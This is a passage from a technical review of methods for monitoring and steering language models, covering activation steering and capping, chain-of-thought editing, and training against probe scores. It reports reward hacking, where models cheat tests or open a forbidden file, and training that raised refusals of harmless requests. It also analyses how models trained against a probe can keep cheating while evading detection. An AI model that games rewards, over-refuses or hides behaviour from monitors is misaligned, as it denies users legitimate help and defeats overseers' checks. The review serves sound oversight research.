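The monitor more than doubled the success rate, but the average reward fell by 14% compared with the same model without it. The agent collected less while staying within the rules. Training with markers did not by itself affect success. The rules identified unsafe moves almost perfectly, which is possible on a small grid but not in most real tasks. Language models that Cui and colleagues trained for the same check were too unreliable to use, even with markers.

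A monitor that only blocked unsafe moves would also have prevented violations. The main comparison doesn't include such a monitor, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recovering earlier moves. The markers may be useful to an internal-state monitor. Zhang and colleagues had to search for words such as "wait" before they could read the activation at an answer, and a marker would give a probe that position directly.

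### Edited reasoning as a record

Developers and text monitors use the chain of thought as evidence of how a model reached its answer, and inserted text can weaken that evidence. In Kim and colleagues' data, a spontaneous question about safety was a good sign that the response would be safe. Once a program inserts such questions, their presence no longer distinguishes safe runs from unsafe ones.

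Inserting "wait" into a model's reasoning would make the word a less reliable sign of uncertainty, because an inserted "wait" isn't evidence that the model is unsure. A spontaneous "wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about 4.5 times per 100 steps in ordinary responses to MMLU questions, but only twice per 100 steps when a probe of its internal state was highly confident throughout.

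An operator can solve this part of the problem by logging the tokens the program inserted, so that a text monitor can ignore them. The text that follows is harder to interpret, because the model may write several paragraphs that agree with the insertion and then give an answer that doesn't. A small check of 30 failed edits found this pattern in about one in six. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found the same fault to some degree in unedited reasoning, so the objection is serious only if editing makes mismatches more common. An operator could test this by continuing each run from the same point with and without the insertion, then comparing how well a text monitor predicts the two sets of answers.

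Removing text can damage the record of a model's reasoning more than adding text does. Suppose a monitor detects a coding model listing the expected test outputs, deletes the list and has the model rewrite the passage. If the model doesn't cheat the second time, the final chain contains no sign that it began to. Beam search has the same effect on a larger scale, because it discards 20 of every 25 candidate steps. Operators using either method should store the discarded text with the monitor's scores, and investigators should read it alongside the final reasoning.

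## Changing activations when they leave their normal range

The methods in the last two sections change a model's token probabilities or its text. Activation steering changes the vectors inside the model, so every later layer works with the altered values.

### Steering always, or only when a reading calls for it

The basic form adds a vector to the activation at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

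Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction of a behaviour such as refusing, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ encourages the behaviour and a negative one discourages it. Developers usually take $v$ from a difference in means, and must test it by steering because a direction can predict a behaviour without causing it.

Adding the vector at every token affects harmless runs too. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, pushed a small Qwen model towards refusal, it declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their solution was conditional activation steering, which uses a second vector $c$ to decide whether to add the first:

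$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h,\ \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad \text{sim}(h,\ \text{proj}_c h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

The projection $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ along $c$, so the reading measures how closely the activation lines up with $c$, in either direction. The function $f$ is 1 when the reading is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. In practice, the program compresses large projections before comparing them. Once the condition holds, the program adds $v$ at every later token, so one mistaken reading can affect the rest of the answer.

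To find $c$, the researchers used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with an ordinary instruction. A search over the training examples then chose the layer, the threshold and the side. They tested the result on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, steered |
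|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, most of which don't resemble requests for help with a crime, so a security engineer or a toxicologist would probably get more refusals than the experiment found. The experiment measured refusals but not the accuracy of the answers, so it shows only part of the loss in capability.

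*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to logic. Models tend to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable, even if the conclusion doesn't follow. The condition vector is used to classify the argument as valid or invalid, which sets the sign of $\alpha$. A refined version raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 15 percentage points. But the classification already answers whether the argument is valid, so the gain may come largely from replacing the model's answer with the monitor's. It would be useful to compare steering with using the classification directly as the answer.

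### Finding the Assistant Axis

Conditional steering needs a specific condition, such as a harmful request. Drift in character has no single clear sign, because a model can turn into many different characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction that separates a model's usual character from all the others. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

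They began with 275 roles, including consultant, debugger, bard and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) and combined each with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the last group. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role.

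They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model in its ordinary character, the Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between this average and the average of the fully played roles:

$$v \propto \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

Here $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector for role $r$ and $R$ is the number of fully played roles. This is the difference in means from the section on probes, applied to characters.

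Lu and colleagues got a similar result from a second analysis, which did not use the Assistant's answers to choose a direction. They found the direction along which the role vectors varied most. It ran from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The Assistant lay almost at one end of this direction but well inside the range on the next nine directions.

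Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. A Qwen model told to act as a debugger normally gave its name as Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience.

### How conversations move along the axis

To study drift, the researchers had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. After every turn, they projected the average activation of the response onto the axis. The models being tested stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

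The average may fall over a conversation mainly because the user's messages become more personal or more philosophical, rather than because drift builds up inside the model. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Both results could occur without accumulated drift. For example, suppose a message explains 60% of the variation in position, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5. The latest message would then explain about 11% of the variation in movement.

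In one case study that supports this reading, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model's position on the axis dropped immediately. After several requests for practical explanations, the model returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

These results also make the user's messages a strong alternative source for a monitor. Lu and colleagues used a model of only 0.6 billion parameters to produce a numerical summary of each message, then predicted the position from that summary. An operator could do the same without access to the larger model's activations.

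The position on the axis is only a moderate guide to harm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it something harmful. The position after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Responses close to the Assistant end were rarely harmful, so the axis identifies safe responses more reliably than harmful ones.

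Fifteen turns is also short compared with many agents' runs. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and how they spoke. Lu and colleagues had found coding conversations stable, but the two studies differ in conversation length and in method. *ContextEcho* used a language model to judge the text and did not read activations. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space, as many agents do, did not reliably reset the drift.

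### The capping rule

Lu and colleagues' correction, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The vector $v$ has length 1, so $h \cdot v$ is the activation's projection onto the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose the projection is 2 and $\tau$ is 5. The minimum of $2 - 5$ and 0 is −3, so the rule adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Adding $3v$ at every token would instead raise that projection from 7 to 10.

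The reading, the threshold and the action are therefore all in one formula. The correction is also just large enough to bring the reading to the threshold, whereas conditional steering adds the same amount however far the reading is past its threshold. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ does not change.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of answers, some given as the Assistant and some as another character. They report that this is roughly the average for Assistant responses. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below $\tau$, so the rule would act regularly in normal conversation as well as in the rare cases where the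 model takes on another character.

The model may not need capping while it reads the user's messages. In a small experiment on one conversation, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) capped Qwen 3 32B only while it wrote its own tokens, which kept its responses near the Assistant end. The cap left the model's position largely unchanged while it read the user's words, so a monitor that includes those words in its average may be measuring the user's character instead of the model's.

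### What capping achieved and what it cost

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to give harmful answers. Without steering, 65 to 89% of responses were harmful, depending on the model. Capping reduced that rate by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A 60% cut would still leave between 26 and 35% of responses harmful, so an operator would need other safeguards against users who deliberately write such prompts.

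The capability tests were GSM8K, IFEval (following exact instructions), MMLU Pro (knowledge in many subjects) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Overall performance on the four tests did not fall, and some settings raised individual scores slightly.

The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by trying many combinations on these same prompts and benchmarks, so the reported result is probably a little better than an operator would get on new material. They also added together the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Finite samples also cannot rule out a small loss.

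A larger gap in the evidence is long reasoning. Of the three models, only Qwen was trained to reason, and the researchers turned its reasoning mode off. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, so capping could still interfere with a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens, for example if the model's position on the axis changes when it argues with itself or tries out an unlikely idea.

The case studies suggest that capping may be most useful in ordinary conversations that go wrong. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and said relatives were worried. The unsteered model called the user a pioneer, while the capped model expressed doubt and encouraged healthier behaviour. In others, unsteered models encouraged isolated users to withdraw further or missed signs of suicidal thoughts. The capped models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people. The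 researchers replayed the same user messages to both versions, which makes the comparison clear but doesn't show how users would have reacted to the better answers.

### Steering the course of reasoning

The Assistant Axis concerns who the model appears to be, but other directions affect how it reasons. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used three small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They collected chains of thought for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label each passage by behaviour, such as expressing uncertainty or backtracking (giving up one approach and trying another). For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the overall average activation. They then chose the layer where adding the resulting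 vector would most change the next-token probabilities.

On 50 new tasks, adding the direction for backtracking increased backtracking, and subtracting the direction reduced it. The directions for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often the behaviours appeared but did not report whether the answers were right. Their limit of 1,000 tokens per response also cuts off most long chains of thought.

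Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, did measure accuracy. Their method, CREST, acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They marked a step as backtracking or checking if it contained a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", and trained a probe on each head to recognise these steps. For the best heads, they computed a direction $v$ from the average activation in such steps. At the end of each new step, CREST removes that direction and restores the original length:

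$$x' = \frac{\|x\|}{\|x-(x\cdot v)v\|}\,\big(x-(x\cdot v)v\big)$$

For example, if $x$ is $(3, 4)$ and $v$ is $(1, 0)$, removing the direction $v$ from $x$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and rescaling the result to the original length of $x$ gives $(0, 5)$. This method has no strength parameter to tune.

In an early version, changing the strength of the push on the heads with the best probes changed how many steps a model took, but doing the same on the heads with the worst probes made almost no difference.

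The table compares CREST with two simpler methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. TIP lowers the probability of words such as "wait", and Dynasor stops the reasoning when the model's answers become consistent. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–24 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 91.6%, 4,020 | 44.4%, 13,709 | 43.3%, 12,139 | 87.5%, 5,912 |
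| TIP | 92.4%, 3,173 | 44.4%, 11,112 | 33.3%, 11,225 | 90.0%, 5,532 |
| Dynasor | 92.0%, 3,619 | 45.1%, 10,314 | 41.0%, 9,360 | 75.0%, 7,809 |
| CREST | 92.4%, 2,661 | 44.4%, 9,488 | 43.3%, 8,083 | 92.5%, 3,937 |

CREST saved about a third of the tokens on every test without losing accuracy. TIP, which needs no access to activations, matched CREST's accuracy on two of the four tests but saved at most 21% of the tokens. This is fairly good evidence that acting on activations can be more efficient than acting on single words. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, Dynasor reached 89.0% accuracy with 3,267 tokens, compared with 84.8% with 4,106 tokens for CREST.

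The claimed gains in accuracy are less convincing than the savings. The largest gain, from 72.5% to 90% on AMC 2023 with the smallest model, is a difference of seven problems out of 40. For the same model on AIME 2025, one of the paper's tables shows a rise from 20% to 30% and another shows 17% to 20.3%. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 32% to 41% on GPQA-Diamond, but its starting score was strangely low. Models of similar and smaller size averaged 57% on these questions in the ReSET experiments on compressed models. The savings were smaller for the strongest model in the study, Qwen3-30B, at less than 9% on every benchmark.

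CREST steers at every step, whether or not checking would be useful at that point. Like early stopping, it can therefore keep a model from detecting a mistake. An operator could reduce this risk by suppressing further checks only when a probe gives the current answer a high score.

Steering can also lengthen reasoning. *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that amplifying a small set of activations in the last few layers and inserting the word "wait" made models reflect on their work more often and become more accurate, without further training. Since the method combines two changes, the improvement can't all be credited to the activations.

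### Steering towards faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it mentions the considerations that led to the answer. Suppose a prompt includes a hint that the answer is C, and the model chooses C because of the hint but writes a justification that doesn't mention it. A text monitor would miss the real reason.

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* found directions for faithfulness in the middle and later layers. In the best case, steering along them recovered 46% of the monitorability that unfaithful reasoning had removed, with side effects below 5%. The side-effect figure does not show how much accuracy was lost, if any. Directions from artificial chains of thought worked about as well as directions from the model's own.

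A model that mentions a hint more often is not necessarily reasoning more faithfully, because it may also be relying on the hint more often. For example, a model might rely on a hint in 40 of 100 cases and admit it in 10. If steering raised those numbers to 80 and 20, the model would still admit only a quarter of the cases, and the hidden cases would double from 30 to 60. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested for this and found that where steering increased admissions, the models relied on hints about as often as before and hid it less often. The study also varied the model, the dataset and the kind of hint, because a steering direction is of little use if it works only in the setting where it was found.

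If this result holds for larger models, steering could make text monitors more effective. An operator would change the internal state to make the written reasoning more informative, then have a language model read it.

### Spreading a push for honesty over many layers

Honesty in the final answer is a related problem. The MASK benchmark first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to state something else. A model that is mistaken but reports its belief counts as honest. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used this benchmark to test how best to divide a push between layers. They gave layer $\ell$ the strength

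$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the layer that gets the strongest push and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the strength falls off on either side. With $\mu = 16$ and $\sigma = 4$, layer 16 gets the full strength, layer 12 gets 61% of it, layer 8 gets 14% and layer 4 gets 1%.

Góral and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. By their main account, the weighted push did better than both no steering and steering at one layer in six of the seven, though their conclusion gives five for the comparison with one layer. These are the honesty scores for three of the models:

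| Model | No steering | One layer | Weighted by depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering at one layer made both Qwen models less honest, even after a search for the best layer and strength. Mistral was the exception among the seven models, and single-layer steering worked best for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a weighted push across layers raised the score from 20.8 to 38.0. In two models, the weighted push also did better than dividing the same total strength evenly or at random between layers, so the improvement doesn't come only from pushing harder.

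The researchers tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores for the whole benchmark, which may have slightly inflated the results. They published no capability results, and the push applies whether or not the model is about to say something false, so an operator would have to measure its effect on ordinary answers.

### When steering works and when it damages the text

Timing affects how well steering works. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues found that reasoning models are easier to steer at tokens where they are uncertain. They suggest that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer.

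Arithmetic may explain part of this effect. Suppose a push raises the logit of one of two tokens by 1. If that token's probability was 50%, it rises to 73%. If it was 1%, it rises to only 2.7%, so the push is much less likely to change the text.

If the monitor detects a problem late, the correction it triggers may no longer work. The operator could apply a stronger correction, but that can damage the text.

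Most current models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the program adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 14.1, so rescaling shrinks the activation's original content to 71% of its former size. With an added vector of length 30, it shrinks to 32%. The layer then receives a strong signal about the steered behaviour but a weak one about the subject, the grammar and the current step of the argument. As with strong guided decoding, the damage can build up as the model continues from its own text.

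CREST avoids some of this by keeping the length constant. Capping pushes the projection only as far as $\tau$, but that push can be large. If $\tau = 5$ and the projection is −20, the push is 25.

In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) labelled more than 50,000 sentences of reasoning with safety behaviours, such as raising a legal concern or planning to refuse, and derived steering directions from them. Moderate strengths, between 1 and 2, usually worked while keeping the text coherent, but the change did not always appear immediately, so steering might have to continue over several sentences. They illustrate the steering with a single prompt and report no capability results.

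Their readings also show how a rule could trigger steering at the wrong time. The direction for recognising a harmful prompt was active at the start of the reasoning even when the request was harmless, such as one about a gift for a ten-year-old who likes science, but it faded as the model read on. Conditional steering triggered by the first few tokens would have changed the whole answer if it had then stayed on.

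Too strong a push can damage a model's output but leave it grammatical, so a test of fluency alone would miss the problem. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen far from the Assistant while it was playing a debugger, it gave its name as C-17 and spoke of praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma turned to mystical, theatrical prose. Accuracy tests would be more likely to catch such damage, but several of the studies above did not include any.

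### Steering compared with a plain instruction

The obvious alternative is an instruction in the prompt, which takes a minute to write, works with closed models and doesn't require searching for layers or thresholds.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues compared conditional steering with prompting as ways to make models answer only one kind of request, such as health questions, and refuse everything else. Conditional steering did better for most of the categories. But they tested small models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

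In *ContextEcho*, a single text reminder largely restored an assistant's usual manner after long coding sessions, and it helped in all 23 models. Those scores measure how a model presents itself, not the quality of its code. More forceful instructions also sharply reduced goal drift in Arike and colleagues' simulated share-trading experiments. Lu and colleagues compared capped models only with unsteered ones, so a short reminder at the right moment might have achieved much of the same improvement.

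Unlike a reminder, steering acts at every token, can vary in strength with the monitor's reading, and takes up no space in the context window. A user can argue with a reminder or bury it under thousands of words, but a cap on activations stays in force whatever the user writes. These advantages matter most in long or hostile conversations. A fair test would use the same monitor to trigger either a reminder or a cap in the same conversations, then compare harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, and accuracy.

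Unlike a reminder, steering leaves no record in the transcript for an investigator to see. Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that steered models often invented reasons for the decisions that steering had caused. Operators should therefore log the monitor's reading, the layers steered and the size of the change at each token.

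## Using the monitor's score in training

Developers can also train the model on the monitor's scores. Unlike steering, this changes the model's behaviour in all later runs, even those without the monitor. But the model may learn to score well without behaving any better, which would leave developers without a reliable check.

### Four uses and their formulas

The most direct use adds the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

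$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, q(h_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $q(h_\theta)$ is the probe's score for the activation, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. The added term is called a regulariser. At each step, training calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Because the activation depends on every layer below the probe, the gradient passes back through the probe into those layers. Training can then adjust them directly so that the same text gets a lower score.

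In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole runs and the developer subtracts the probe's score from each run's reward. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r - \lambda s\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the probe's score for the run, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. The last term keeps the model $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_0$, the model at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it does so. Training usually treats $s$ as a plain number, so no gradient passes through the probe. It makes low-scoring runs more likely, but has no direct instruction for changing the score of a given run.

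Developers can also use the score only to prepare the training data. If $D$ is the original dataset and $\tau$ a threshold, the filtered dataset is

$$D' = \{x \in D : q(h(x)) \le \tau\}$$

The score can also help to label examples. For instance, a person choosing between two answers can use it to spot one that may be a lie.

The fourth use is activation steering during training, or preventative steering. The program adds the direction $v$ of an unwanted trait to the activations while the model learns, then removes it before release:

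$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \quad \text{(during training only)}$$

Adding the monitor's direction for an unwanted trait during training can reduce the pressure on the model to learn that trait. This method does not use the monitor's score.

### How large the penalty has to be

Consider again the model that hard-codes the answers its tests expect. Suppose a run earns a reward $r$ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and the probe gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The table shows the total reward, $r - \lambda s$, for four runs.

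| Run | Task reward | Probe score | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 1.5$ | Total, $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheats, tests pass | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −2.60 |
| Honest, tests fail | 0 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Cheats in a way the probe partly misses, tests pass | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Honest but wrongly flagged, tests pass | 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −1.80 |

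At $\lambda = 1$, the dishonest success scores higher than the honest failure, so training favours cheating. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the honest failure scores higher. The two scores are equal at $\lambda = 1/(0.9 - 0.1) = 1.25$, which is the difference in task reward divided by the difference in probe score.

A larger penalty can't correct a probe that ranks runs in the wrong order. The cheating run that the probe partly missed scores below the honest failure only when $\lambda$ is above 3.33, but at $\lambda = 4$ the honest success that the probe wrongly flagged scores −1.80, lower than both.

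The penalty also doesn't need to make cheating worse than failure if the model sometimes succeeds honestly during training. At $\lambda = 1$, an honest success with a probe score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.90, far more than the detected cheat, so a small penalty may be enough.

### Suppressing a shortcut

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty of this kind at Goodfire in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs the model several times on each problem and reinforces the runs with above-average rewards. The model had to combine numbers from a file into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target and forbade the model to open a second file, which contained the target itself. The reward was 1 for a correct first attempt, 0.9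 for a correct second attempt, and 0 for failure.

The probe's score for a run was its highest reading at any token. The researchers expressed this as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the group of 32 attempts, and set $\lambda$ to 0.4. At full strength, a successful cheat one standard deviation above the average would receive a reward of 0.6, which is more than an honest failure one below the average (0.4) but much less than an honest success one below it (1.4).

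Without the probe-based penalty, the share of runs that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the penalty, this behaviour almost disappeared, and by the end the model solved 96 to 98% of problems honestly. A penalty based on a random direction didn't have this effect, so the result depended on what the probe had learned. Discarding the cheating runs before each update worked in only one of three training runs.

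The result also held on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, although the experiment included no chess training. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. Models trained with a probe penalty opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48 to 71% honestly. The model trained without a penalty cheated in 99% of puzzles.

The arithmetic task was unusually favourable to the method. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn the full reward without cheating once it noticed this pattern. Its honest successes may be due more to the pattern than to better arithmetic. On a task with no feasible honest solution, the model could only have cheated or failed.

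### Paying for better corrections

Probes can supply most of the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT in long answers about subjects such as law, biology and history.

As the model writes, one probe locates each factual claim and another estimates whether it is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the program prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by the original model's ratings for legibility and relevance. The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so training can change what the model writes but not how the frozen copy represents a given text.

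Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the examples used to train the probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade the first 300 training steps as well would have cost about \$344,000. Grading them with the probes cost about \$3,800.

The reported result is 58% fewer false claims, but this includes the effect of using the monitor at run time. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made around 31% fewer false claims, so about half of the total reduction didn't require training on the score. The full result also depended on generating 32 corrections for each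 flagged claim and using the probes to help choose the best.

The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not improve simply by saying less. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them.

Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a fall this large on the full test would be unlikely to be chance. The results are weak evidence about long reasoning. The original model scored 23% on MATH, compared with 84% in Google's published results, so much of its mathematical ability didn't show up either before or after training. Gemini labelled the training examples and also judged the final answers, so it may have made the same errors in both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

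### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Fel and colleagues compared a penalty in the loss with a reward from a frozen copy on two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. The loss penalty followed Libon and colleagues (2026), whose method lets gradients pass through the probe. The reward used a difference in means between harmful and safe answers.

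The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well the original probe separated harmful from safe answers when applied to the trained model's activations.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | New safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, penalty in the loss | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
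| Mistral, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, penalty in the loss | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy's reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and preserved the probe, but it also caused many more refusals. On safe requests that had not been used to choose the model, the share Mistral answered fell from 91% to 67%, though Fel and colleagues describe the change as a few more refusals. Their selection rule allowed part of this loss, because they chose the least harmful version that answered at least 80% of the safe requests used for selection and kept at least 95% of its general usefulness.

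For a text-based comparison, the researchers also trained Mistral on the preferences of a language model that judged its answers. This lowered harmfulness only to 0.25, but Mistral still answered 92% of safe requests in the first set and 91% in the second. In a harder test that pushed the model to comply, its harmfulness was 0.55, compared with 0.04 after training on the frozen copy's reward. An operator of a general assistant might still prefer the text-based training, with a run-time monitor to catch some of the remaining harm.

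Longer training made the frozen copy's reward less useful. Models began to write long moralising passages or repeat refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

### The objection, premise by premise

The main argument against training on a monitor's score goes as follows:

1. Training makes low scores more likely.
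2. A model can get a low score by behaving better, or by behaving as before in a way the monitor no longer recognises.
3. The score is equally low in both cases, so training favours better behaviour only if it is easier to reach.
4. A low score after training is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before.

Suppose a probe flags 90% of cheating runs and 5% of honest ones, and 10% of runs involve cheating before training. After training, the share of flagged runs has fallen by more than half. The table shows two very different situations that could explain the drop.

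| | Before training | After: the model cheats less | After: the probe has stopped working |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs that cheat | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Cheating runs the probe catches | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| All runs flagged | 13.5% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Unflagged runs that cheat | 1.2% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The developer can hardly use the flag rate to tell these situations apart. If the probe has stopped working, an unflagged run is about eight times as likely to involve cheating as it was before training.

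Some models trained against a detector have kept the unwanted behaviour while escaping detection, so what the second premise describes can happen. The dispute is mostly about the third premise. Prasad and colleagues argue that learning to make good corrections was easier than fooling the probes in their experiment. They accept that this could change with more training.

### Whether gradients pass through the probe

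Experiments by Fel and colleagues suggest that how the score is used to update the model's parameters strongly affects whether the probe stays accurate. In the arithmetic task, letting gradients pass through the score lowered the original probe's balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57. Without those gradients, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. The models had almost stopped cheating in both cases, so good behaviour did not mean that the probe was still accurate.

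Even in the better result, accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90, which raised the average error from 2% to between 10% and 13%. An operator who kept the original probe would have to measure its false alarms and misses again.

The same difference appeared in the harmfulness experiments. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on Mistral, it was 0.30, worse than guessing. When the researchers used the same probe's score as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 over 50 updates.

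The formulas suggest why. A gradient through the probe can change the activations for a text without changing the text. A reward acts only through the model's choice of text, so the model's easiest way to raise it may well be to write something better. But training on the reward still changes the parameters, which can change the activations too.

In these tests, the trained model processed text it had not written. The arithmetic test used runs by the original model, and the harmfulness test used answers from an existing dataset. The results therefore show whether a probe can still detect familiar examples of the behaviour, but not whether it would detect a new form of cheating that emerged during training.

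### Replies to the objection

A developer can keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model really cheats less or the first probe has stopped working. Suppose the second monitor flags 80% of cheating runs and 5% of honest ones, and training has not affected it. It would flag 5.8% of all runs if cheating had fallen from 10% of runs to 1%, and 12.5% if cheating had stayed at 10% and the first probe had stopped detecting it.

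The second monitor has to fail in different ways from the first. Two probes trained on the same examples may lose their accuracy together, so a text monitor may be a better partner for a probe. Even when developers keep a monitor out of the reward, changing the reward after each alarm until the alarms stop still selects for models that don't trigger it. This selection pressure is much weaker than a gradient, but it could matter over many training runs.

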